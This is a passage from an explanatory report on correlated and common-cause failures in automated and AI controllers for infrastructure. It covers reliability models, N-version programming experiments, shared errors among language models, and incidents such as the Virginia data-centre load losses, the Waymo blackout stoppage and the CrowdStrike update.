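With $k=0.001$, 1,000 batteries remove the shortage exactly. With 1,500, the batteries overshoot and create a surplus half as large as the original shortage, but the swings die away. With 2,500, each swing is one and a half times as large as the one before. Testing a single battery would reveal nothing wrong in any of these cases.

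Delayed information makes the problem worse. *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) analyses a mathematical network of agents that adjust towards one another using information that is out of date by a time $\tau$. The network settles only if $\tau<\pi/(2\lambda_n)$, where $\lambda_n$ grows with the strength of the agents' reactions to one another, so agents that react more strongly need fresher information. The model contains no AI and no infrastructure data, but a fast learned controller that relies on a slow measurement system would face the same trade-off.

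*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) studied language-model agents in a simplified financial market. When the agents received misleading information, the market's tracking error was five to seven times as large as with random noise alone, because the agents went wrong together. Whether the same thing happens outside markets is an open question. An attacker could also exploit a shared model, update or signal to cause a large failure.

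### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers often use the beta-factor model to estimate how far shared causes defeat redundancy. Suppose that each of $n$ units fails on a given day with probability $p$. The model attributes a share $\beta$ of that probability to a common cause that disables every unit at once, and the rest to independent faults. The probability that all the units fail is then approximately

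$$P(\text{all } n \text{ fail})\approx\beta p+\big[(1-\beta)p\big]^n$$

The second term shrinks so quickly with each extra controller that only $\beta p$ matters beyond the first few. Adding an eleventh controller, for example, does not protect against a cause that would disable all eleven.

Consider a company that replaces ten conventional controllers with ten AI controllers. The figures are invented to show the effect:

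| | Ten conventional controllers | Ten AI controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of each, $p$ | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Share from a common cause, $\beta$ | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Expected failures per day | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Probability that all ten fail | about 0.00001 | about 0.00005 |

Individual failures fall tenfold, but the loss of all ten becomes five times more likely, happening about once in 55 years instead of once in 270. The new controllers would be better on both counts only if $\beta$ stayed below 0.1, because a tenfold fall in $p$ can offset at most a tenfold rise in $\beta$. The hundred pumping stations that all failed on the same day were the extreme case, with $\beta=1$.

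Operating experience is a poor guide to $\beta$. In this example, the company would have about a 70% chance of running its AI controllers for twenty years without a joint failure, even though half of each controller's failure probability comes from a shared cause. Engineers therefore have to estimate $\beta$ largely from what the units have in common, and the safety standard IEC 61508 includes a method for doing so.

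The beta-factor model is crude because its common cause always disables either every unit or none. In reality, a bad update might reach six of ten controllers before someone stops it. Nuclear risk studies often use models with more parameters, which assign separate probabilities to losing two, three or more units. The beta-factor model also does not cover cars that charge in unison, because none of the cars has failed.

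### Why separately built systems fail together

Even when different teams build the controllers without any contact, $\beta$ is usually not close to zero. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that this is because some situations are harder to handle than others, and a hard situation is hard for everyone.

Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a version of a program, built by a randomly chosen team, fails on the input $x$. If two teams work separately, both versions fail on that particular input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all the inputs that the programs will meet gives

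$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta^2]=E[\theta]^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Independent failures would give only the first term, $E[\theta]^2$. The second term, the variance of $\theta$, is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, the two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though neither team copied anything.

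The effect can be large. Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. An average version then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, the chance of two versions failing together would be one in a million. The actual chance is $0.01\times0.1^2$, or one in ten thousand, 100 times higher. If one version fails, the input must be one of the hard 1%, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.1% to 10%.

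The chance that a larger group of controllers all fail together depends heavily on how hard the hard inputs are. In the previous example, ten separately built versions would still almost never all fail together. But suppose that $\theta$ is 0.9 on one input in a thousand and zero elsewhere. An average version fails about as often as before, yet all ten now fail together with probability 0.00035, so $\beta$ is about 0.39. A heatwave outside the range of every controller's training data could be an input of this kind. Distribution shift can therefore raise $\beta$ as well as $p$.

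Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a refinement that Littlewood and Miller published in 1989. If two teams use different methods, each method has its own pattern of difficulty, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail})=E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance can be negative, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent versions would. Bishop reports a case of this in experimental programs for nuclear reactor protection, none of which used AI. A fault in one program could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and a fault in the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two could never be wrong together. The practical question is how to choose development methods that tend to produce failures on different inputs.

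### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently comes from Knight and Leveson (1986), *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output, relies on that assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked alone from one specification, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The resulting 27 versions then ran on a million further test cases.

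Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so the shared faults weren't a product of one university's teaching.

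Several of the shared mistakes were subtle mathematical errors. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent on paper but not on a computer with limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also qualifies. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes.

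Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, some because the programmers were students. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses critics of misdescribing the work. Bishop's reservation is about the missile program itself, which combines many conditions with OR logic. This hides an internal error unless all the other conditions are false. The same inputs expose hidden errors in every version, so the versions can fail together even when their internal errors are unrelated. He suggests that the missile problem may be something of a worst case for this masking. But he also reports dependent failures in later experiments on flight control and navigation, where masking was slight, so masking can't fully explain why versions fail together.

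Testing also cannot easily establish that programs fail independently where independence matters most. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. If two programs fail together once in a million hours, showing this would take far more than a million hours of testing, so a regulator who wants that level of safety has to rely on some other argument.

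### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

There is much more data on shared errors among language models than among human programmers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used public leaderboards, which record how models answer standard test questions. On one leaderboard, 71 models had answered about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

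Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even across companies and architectures. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, because two good models that both choose the true answer will both be marked wrong if the key is mistaken. But *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, which did not use exam questions, reports a similar pattern among market agents. Two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company.

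A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A utility that bought from both suppliers for safety might have bought nearly the same model twice, with no way to find out from the vendors' documents.

Several copies of one model are worth very little as independent opinions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average error correlation $\rho$ of about 0.68 between agents that ran the same model. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

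$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

For ten agents it gives about 1.4. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. That difference is within the margin of error, so adding nine agents did not measurably improve accuracy.

Tests on computer code are closer to engineering. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 attempts, 48 of which passed the entry test. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake by using the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Although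 AI wrote the programs, they were conventional code.

Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times by itself; the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. When two members of a group had the same fault, the wrong answer won the vote, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

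The most thorough of these studies, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), covered 224 programming problems and twelve models. It measured how much of the benefit of independent failures a majority vote delivers. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of that benefit, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference, and changing the programming language made only a small one.

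Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary tests. The overlap was 2.0 standard deviations above the level expected from independent failures on ordinary tests, and 3.4 above it on edge cases. Part of the increase arises because each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, and this score rises with the number of tests. A smaller increase remains after adjusting for this. This is a concern for infrastructure because emergencies are edge cases.

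Studies disagree about whether stronger models fail in more similar ways. Kim and colleagues found that they do on exam questions, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weak ones. The two teams used different measures. Kim's team checked whether two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer, while Nogueira's checked whether two programs fail on the same tests. It is therefore unsafe to assume that better AI controllers will have either more or fewer failures in common.

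### From language models to controllers

The language-model results apply most directly to control-room assistants and to agents like the one that ran the simulated sewer. Two such products from different companies may have learned from much of the same text and may therefore have similar gaps. A small neural network that controls one pump has learned nothing from the internet. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) likewise analyse language-model agents and do not claim that their analysis extends to narrow reinforcement learning.

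Learned controllers may fail together less often than models on a leaderboard, which all answer the same questions. Pumping stations in different cities rarely experience the same storm, and a controller trained on its own plant's data will have gaps that reflect that plant. A pump controller can also often correct a bad command before it does harm, because it receives a new water level reading a few minutes later, whereas a model gets only one attempt at an exam question.

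Other features of controllers make simultaneous failure more likely. Power grids have few good simulators, and engineers tend to reuse reward functions and algorithms that have worked elsewhere. For example, the three agents that corrected frequency on East China Grid data all left lines overloaded, probably because training had rewarded the same thing, although the reported totals are not detailed enough to tell how often they failed in the same cases. A continental heatwave or a drop in grid frequency also reaches many sites at once.

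The mechanism carries over to AI controllers because Eckhardt and Lee's formula needs only inputs that vary in difficulty, whether people, language models or reinforcement learning produced the versions. But nobody can convert Kim's 60% or Nogueira's 43% into a $\beta$ for voltage controllers. To estimate that $\beta$, researchers would need to repeat the 1986 experiment with many controllers from different suppliers, run them all on the same large set of simulated disturbances, and count how often they fail together. Such a test would still miss any condition that the simulator leaves out.

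### What diversity buys and what it costs

Making the controllers different helps, as both experiments with AI-written code found, but each kind of difference removes only some of what they have in common.

| What differs | What it can prevent | What the controllers may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gaps in one site's records | Conditions that no site has recorded |
| Learning method | Errors peculiar to one algorithm | Simulator, reward and operating limits |
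| Vendor | One company's bugs and bad updates | Cloud provider, forecasts, underlying public models |
| Physical means of protection | Many faults in the control software | Sensors, power supply, mistaken goals |

If the company in the earlier example buys five of its ten AI controllers from each of two vendors, still with $p=0.0001$ and $\beta=0.5$, a common cause at either vendor disables only five controllers. If the vendors' failures were unrelated, all ten would practically never fail together. More realistically, suppose that when all of one vendor's controllers fail, there is a one-in-ten chance that the other's do too. All ten then fail with probability 0.000005, a tenth of the probability with a single vendor. Using two vendors can therefore be worthwhile even when their failures are far from independent.

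However, splitting the ten controllers between two vendors roughly doubles the probability of losing at least five, from 0.00005 to nearly 0.0001, because there are now two sets of bugs and two update channels. The tradeoff is a good one for a water company that can manage with five stations. For a grid that can tolerate the loss of only one element at a time, losing five controllers may be almost as bad as losing ten.

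Diversity also costs money and can lower quality. Each product needs its own tests, updates and trained staff, a burden that ended one of PJM's forecasting projects. If one vendor's controller is clearly better, a mixed fleet puts a worse controller at half the sites, so mixing helps only if the added controllers are good enough. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of five programs from a single model were right 94% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed groups, although the single-model groups gained less from voting. The single-model groups probably did better because more of them came from strong models.

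Shared requirements are a harder problem because every vendor works to them. Bishop reviews an experiment in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote protection software for a reactor. All the faults that remained came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. In a German experiment, the specification caused only 12 of 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 left after acceptance testing. Testing removes programming faults more easily than specification faults, so the faults that survive are disproportionately the ones vendors share. For an AI controller, the reward function is part of the requirements. If a regulator or an industry body recommended one that gave too little weight to line overloads, vendors would train different networks to make the same mistake.

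Using several controllers at one site adds another difficulty because they have to agree on an action. Bishop gives the example of two trains approaching a junction, where it is safe to hold either train as long as the programs choose the same one. Similarly, one grid controller might relieve an overloaded line by sending power along a northern route and another by using a southern route, and carrying out half of each plan could be worse than following either one. Disagreement is easiest to handle where there is a safe way to stop. Knight and Leveson mention a conventional Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever its two programs differed. A grid has no equivalent safe stop, because cutting off the power is the harm the controllers are there to prevent.

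Disagreement between separately built controllers is more useful before installation, when engineers can run them on the same simulated events and investigate each difference. Researchers who tried this on the reactor programs exposed 31 of 33 distinct faults. Agreement is weaker evidence, because controllers that share a fault will agree on the wrong action. A second AI model that checks the first has the same limitation. Kim and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same ones.

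Recent research therefore measures models' joint behaviour instead of counting vendors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that a useful audit must estimate how models' behaviour is related and check that estimate against actual failures. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) studies how to train a group of models so that they are rarely all wrong about the same case. Its examples are bank loans and job applications, but the goal would suit a fleet of controllers equally well. A buyer could then accept a slightly less accurate controller because it fails at different times from those already installed.

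None of this helps much when controllers all react to the same signal. Cars from ten manufacturers will still start charging at once if they all respond to the same price at the same moment. A random delay before each car starts is more useful here, as is a limit on how quickly the whole group may change its demand.

The greatest protection probably comes from systems that differ in what they physically do. Bishop describes Canada's CANDU reactors, in which two different conventional computer systems each trigger a separate shutdown mechanism. The systems do not need to vote on a shutdown, and a mistake in one program leaves the other mechanism available. A flood defence would gain the same advantage by combining AI-controlled pumps with an overflow channel that works by gravity, but not by using two brands of AI pump controller trained on the same record of past storms.

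## What has happened when many automatic controls acted at once?

Most of the well-documented cases involve ordinary automation. For example, battery systems across Virginia's data centres switched on together, and one security update disabled millions of computers. The main AI case is a robotaxi fleet that blocked streets during a blackout. In several cases, each unit worked as intended, but the units' combined effect caused the trouble.

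### Virginia's data centres

Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Their computers can crash if the voltage drops for even a fraction of a second, so each site has uninterruptible power supplies, which switch the computers to batteries or a spinning flywheel as soon as the grid's voltage goes out of range. If the problem lasts, diesel generators take over. Equipment vendors and site owners choose the settings that determine when the power supplies switch.

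Short voltage dips are normal on a power grid. The voltage near a short circuit collapses until protective relays disconnect the line. Most of these faults are temporary, such as a lightning strike or a branch that falls clear, so the relays automatically reconnect the line after a pause. If the fault remains, the voltage dips again and the relays disconnect the line again.

On 10 July 2024, a permanent fault on a 230-kilovolt line caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports that each dip lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and took the voltage down to between 25% and 40% of normal. The relays worked correctly every time, but the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres whose own equipment had disconnected it.

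Most of that load disconnected because some sites count dips. In a typical scheme, a site switches to backup power after three dips within a minute and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts dropped off the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. NERC's timings show no more than four dips in any one minute, so a site set to disconnect after five would have stayed connected.

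A sudden loss of demand leaves a grid with more generation than it needs. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators had to lower it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise voltage. The grid was unharmed, but NERC warned that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large generators but not of large loads.

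A much larger disconnection followed on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary findings from PJM and the local utility, Dominion Energy. A conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled free from its fitting, which had overheated, apparently because its bolts were badly tightened. The relays again cleared the fault correctly, within 50 milliseconds each time. A first wave of 2,970 megawatts moved to backup power, which raised the grid voltage, and the high voltage then caused a second wave of 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM describes the event as the largest of its kind that it has experienced and puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, although the preliminary figures for the two waves add up to more.

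The second wave resembled a cascading failure, because the first sites to disconnect raised the voltage, which made others disconnect. High voltage also spread the Iberian blackout of April 2025. In Virginia, the disturbance ended after the second wave. The frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, and operators brought the balance of generation and demand back within permitted limits in nine minutes (the standard allows 30). The data centres reconnected within half an hour. PJM reports no significant effect on reliability, but the events are getting larger. Similar disconnections in the same area in July 2024 and February 2025 each involved about 1,500 megawatts, and the data centres in Loudoun County alone can draw more than 4,200 megawatts.

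Each data centre protected itself by switching to batteries, as it was designed to, but together the sites removed nearly 4% of PJM's demand in little over a minute. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, by Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, explains why the settings that trigger the switch are so cautious. Switching costs a site almost nothing, while losing a rack of servers is very expensive. Companies then copied the same reference designs from campus to campus.

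Engineers disagree about what needs fixing. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, considers the data centres too sensitive to voltage. Savalia blames the 2024 loss on two uncoordinated protection schemes, the line's automatic reconnection and the sites' dip counters. If Savalia is right, making sites tolerate a slightly lower voltage would have helped little, because the dips were deep enough to be counted anyway. A counter that allowed for normal reconnection attempts would have kept most of the load on the grid. The preliminary findings for 2026 do not establish whether counters were responsible again. They may have been, because Dominion's timeline puts the first loss 24 seconds after the line first opened, and the line had reconnected to the fault more than once by then.

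Regulators had begun to act shortly before the second event. On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to write the first enforceable reliability standards for data centres and other computing loads and submit them by 31 December. According to PJM, this first phase will cover connection requirements and the data that sites must supply for planners' models. PJM does not expect minimum requirements for ride-through, which means staying connected while voltage or frequency is briefly abnormal, until 2027. A site that disconnected in July could therefore meet the first phase without changing the settings that caused it to disconnect. Texas's own ride-through rules took effect earlier, on 1 August 2026.

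In these disconnections, the equipment that switched the buildings' computers to backup power followed conventional settings that an engineer can look up. No AI controller was involved, although some of those computers train or run AI models.

### Waymo's fleet in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis are closed-loop AI controllers. Learned software drives them, and remote staff give advice when a car requests it. The car should treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as a human driver would. Sometimes it first sends a confirmation request to a remote worker and waits for the reply.

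On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals began to go out around noon, and Waymo's fleet coped well for several hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation from remote staff rose far above their usual volume, and the staff fell behind. Some cars waited at junctions for replies, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes a passenger whose car stopped at a crowded junction a minute from his destination. He tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, then got out and walked.

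The cars stopped together because they ran the same software, met the same conditions and relied on the same pool of remote workers. Confirmation from a remote worker is normally quick, but it can take a long time when many cars need it at once. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to free particular cars first. That is hard to organise if the system treats every car as independent. Smith also speculates that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would.

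Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars operated in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with Waymo's figures. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since at most 829 cars were there. Waymo adds that congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the dark traffic signals. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many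 remote workers it had for each car.

At least three of the cars stopped by the blackout directly hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

AI was driving the cars, but public accounts do not attribute the stoppage to a wrong driving decision by the learned software. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale.

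The reason for the surge at 5 p.m. is less clear, because Waymo's two accounts do not explain what triggers the software's requests for confirmation at a junction. The sun set at about that time, and the passenger in Mijares Torres's report saw many people crossing the unlit junction on foot. If the trigger is a learned estimate of uncertainty, darkness and crowds may have caused distribution shift across the whole fleet at once, but if it is a written rule, the surge had a more conventional cause.

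Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in the cars' requests for confirmation from remote staff. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. This should reduce the staff's workload, but it gives the cars a new shared input. If someone marked the wrong region, every car there would simultaneously start crossing junctions with fewer confirmations.

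California's official follow-up has dealt mostly with procedures. In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. In August, the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a large expansion of the service. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, citing the blackout as an example. Staff replied that the cars' safe operation on public roads was a matter for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Commissioner Baker's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) covers exemptions, permits and airports, and none of its headings concerns the blackout. The detailed public figures therefore come from the company and the city, not from an independent technical investigation.

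### Other robotaxi stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police attributed this to a "system failure", and a traffic officer said it had affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters (2026). The commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026) reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger who spent nearly two hours stuck on an elevated road. Police said nobody was injured.

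The commentary attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a built-in safety response of stopping on the spot. A customer-service worker also told one passenger that the network had failed. If this explanation is right, a shared service failed in Wuhan, and the fallback in each car made a hundred of them obstacles. But it is not an official finding. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause, although its cars had returned to some outer districts in August.

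In response to the Wuhan stoppage, China paused new licences for autonomous vehicles and barred existing operators from expanding their fleets until the investigation was over, Smy reports, citing Bloomberg. A draft national standard would require a car to use its own systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance.

Waymo had further trouble in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when dozens of its cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The cars were all in the same traffic jam, so they could have failed together without a fault in the driving software. The city's mayor then asked for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's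 *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, describes proposed federal standards that would keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

Waymo acted earlier when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* reports that the company tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at around 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled elsewhere. The disruption was far smaller than in the blackout, though a forecast storm gives more warning than a substation fire.

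A fleet can share a flaw without failing all at once. In June 2026, a recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, California ordered the company to stop driving on freeways. Waymo linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The construction-zone incidents may be a clearer example of a mistake by learned driving software than the blackout was. But a car could make the mistake only when it reached such a site, so the errors came one at a time. The order, in contrast, affected every Waymo car on the state's freeways at once.

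### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

Bernabeu compares Virginia's data centres to the inverters of wind and solar plants, which also used to disconnect during minor disturbances. An inverter converts the output of solar panels into the grid's alternating current, which in Europe runs at 50 hertz. From the mid-2000s, German connection rules made inverters on local networks switch off immediately if the frequency went above 50.2 hertz. When rooftop panels were rare, this was a sensible way to protect equipment and reduce a surplus of power.

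The rule that solar inverters switch off at 50.2 hertz became dangerous as solar power grew. By the early 2010s, more than 10,000 megawatts of German solar capacity had this setting, while the continental European grid held reserves for a sudden loss of about 3,000 megawatts. On a sunny day, a moderate surplus of power could have pushed the frequency to 50.2 hertz and switched off all these inverters together, causing a shortage far larger than the reserves could cover. The frequency had already exceeded that level in November 2006, when a disturbance split the European grid into three parts and the frequency in one of them rose above 51 hertz.

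The mass disconnection never happened, so the damage was the cost of preventing it. From 2012, German law required the refitting of about 315,000 solar installations. Newer rules also replaced the sudden switch-off with a gradual one. If an inverter is producing $P_0$ when the frequency passes 50.2 hertz, it reduces its output by

$$\Delta P = 0.4\,P_0\,(f-50.2)\qquad\text{for } 50.2\le f\le 51.5$$

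where $f$ is the frequency in hertz. At 50.3 hertz, inverters producing 10,000 megawatts would give up 400 megawatts under the new rule, compared with all 10,000 under the old one.

The inverters used no AI. Engineers could read the threshold in the connection rules and multiply it by the installed capacity, so they found the problem on paper before it caused a blackout.

### Britain's air traffic failure

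Before an aircraft enters British airspace, a computer system at the air traffic control company NATS reads its flight plan and extracts the part of the route that controllers need. A second system stands by in case the first fails. On 28 August 2023, NATS received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that would cross Britain. The route included two waypoints named DVL, one in North Dakota and the other in Normandy.

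The software found where the flight would enter British airspace and then looked for where it would leave. The exact exit point was not listed in the original plan, so the program searched for the next waypoint along the route, which was the DVL in Normandy. It matched this to the DVL in North Dakota, which put the exit before the entry. The program could not process that result and shut down to avoid passing wrong data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down in the same way, and both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

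The main and backup systems failed together because they ran identical software. Their setup also guaranteed that the backup would receive the input that had just stopped the main system. Past performance did not indicate this risk, as the system had handled more than 15 million flight plans since 2018.

Staff had to process flight plans by hand, which was much slower, so NATS restricted the number of flights. The automatic system was down for around six hours, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. No AI was involved, and engineers could trace the failure to particular steps in the program and wrote a fix.

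### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for signs of an attack. Because attackers keep changing their methods, the company frequently sends out small files that describe new patterns to look for. On 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty one to Windows computers around the world. The file made the software look for a 21st input when only 20 were supplied. The software then read memory it should not have read, which crashed Windows.

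The computers failed together because they received the same file at almost the same time. CrowdStrike had not released it to a small group of customers first, and the automatic check that should have caught the error had a bug. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then many computers were crashing every time they started, so they could not download the correction, and technicians often had to repair them one by one.

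Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashed computers included some at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The security product includes machine-learning models, but the faulty file belonged to a conventional pattern-matching component.

### What carries over to learned controllers

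Regulators and buyers usually test one controller at a time, and only some of these failures would have shown up in such a test.

| Case | What the units had in common | Could a test of one unit have revealed the problem? | AI controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia data centres | Similar designs and the same voltage dips | No, each site protected itself | No |
| San Francisco robotaxis | Software and remote staff | No, a single car would have had a prompt reply | Yes, but a human backlog was the immediate cause |
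| Wuhan robotaxis | Possibly a cloud connection | In part, by cutting the connection | Yes, cause not disclosed |
| German inverters | Frequency threshold | No, each inverter followed the rule | No |
| UK air traffic | Identical software and the same flight plan | Yes, but only with a rare kind of plan | No |
| CrowdStrike | One update | Yes, on an affected Windows computer | No |

Failures that a single-unit test would miss can occur whether the units' behaviour was designed or learned. If reinforcement learning chose when a data centre should disconnect from the grid, and the reward covered only the site's own servers, disconnecting early would barely reduce the reward. Training would therefore probably produce the same caution that human designers chose. Sites with separately trained policies might disconnect at slightly different moments, which would soften the effect on the grid. But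 if one vendor sold the same trained policy to every site, they would disconnect together, as before.

The bigger difference with learned controllers is that a shared threshold is harder to find and repair. The German engineers could read their threshold in a rule, and NERC learned about the dip counters by talking to data-centre owners. A neural network may also switch abruptly at some combination of voltage, temperature and load, but nobody has written that combination down. Engineers would have to find it by experiment, and might find it only after it had caused a disturbance.

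The cases are a poor guide to how often such failures happen. They are well known because something went wrong or nearly did, and there is no matching count of the voltage dips that data centres rode through or the updates that caused no trouble. They also cannot show what share of failures have a common cause, for either conventional or learned controls.

None of these cases is a power, water or communications outage caused by a learned controller. The San Francisco stoppage comes closest because the cars disrupted transport, but it began with a conventional power failure and grew because too little human help was available. Even if no such outage were on record anywhere, that would be weak evidence of safety. Few AI controllers have had closed-loop authority over equipment whose failure could cut off a city, and an investigator who finds that a valve closed at the wrong time may not record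 whether a learned model sent the command.

Running more copies of a controller adds little evidence that joint failures are rare. Suppose 100 identical AI controllers run for five years without a joint failure. That is 500 controller-years of experience with individual faults, but only five years of experience with events that affect the whole fleet. If joint failures occurred at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of seeing none in five years would be $e^{-5\lambda}$. This chance falls to 5% only when $\lambda$ reaches about 0.6, so five years without a joint failure would be consistent with an average of one every two or three years.

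## Why is a failure of a learned controller hard to diagnose?

After conventional equipment fails, engineers can often point to a wrong setting. A learned controller usually has no such setting, so investigators must work out by experiment why it acted as it did. Missing records also make failures hard to diagnose. The inquiry into the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which involved conventional equipment, took almost 11 months and could not explain some disconnections because plant owners had no recordings of them. A learned controller with complete records could be easier to investigate than a human operator.

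### A wrong threshold and a wrong policy

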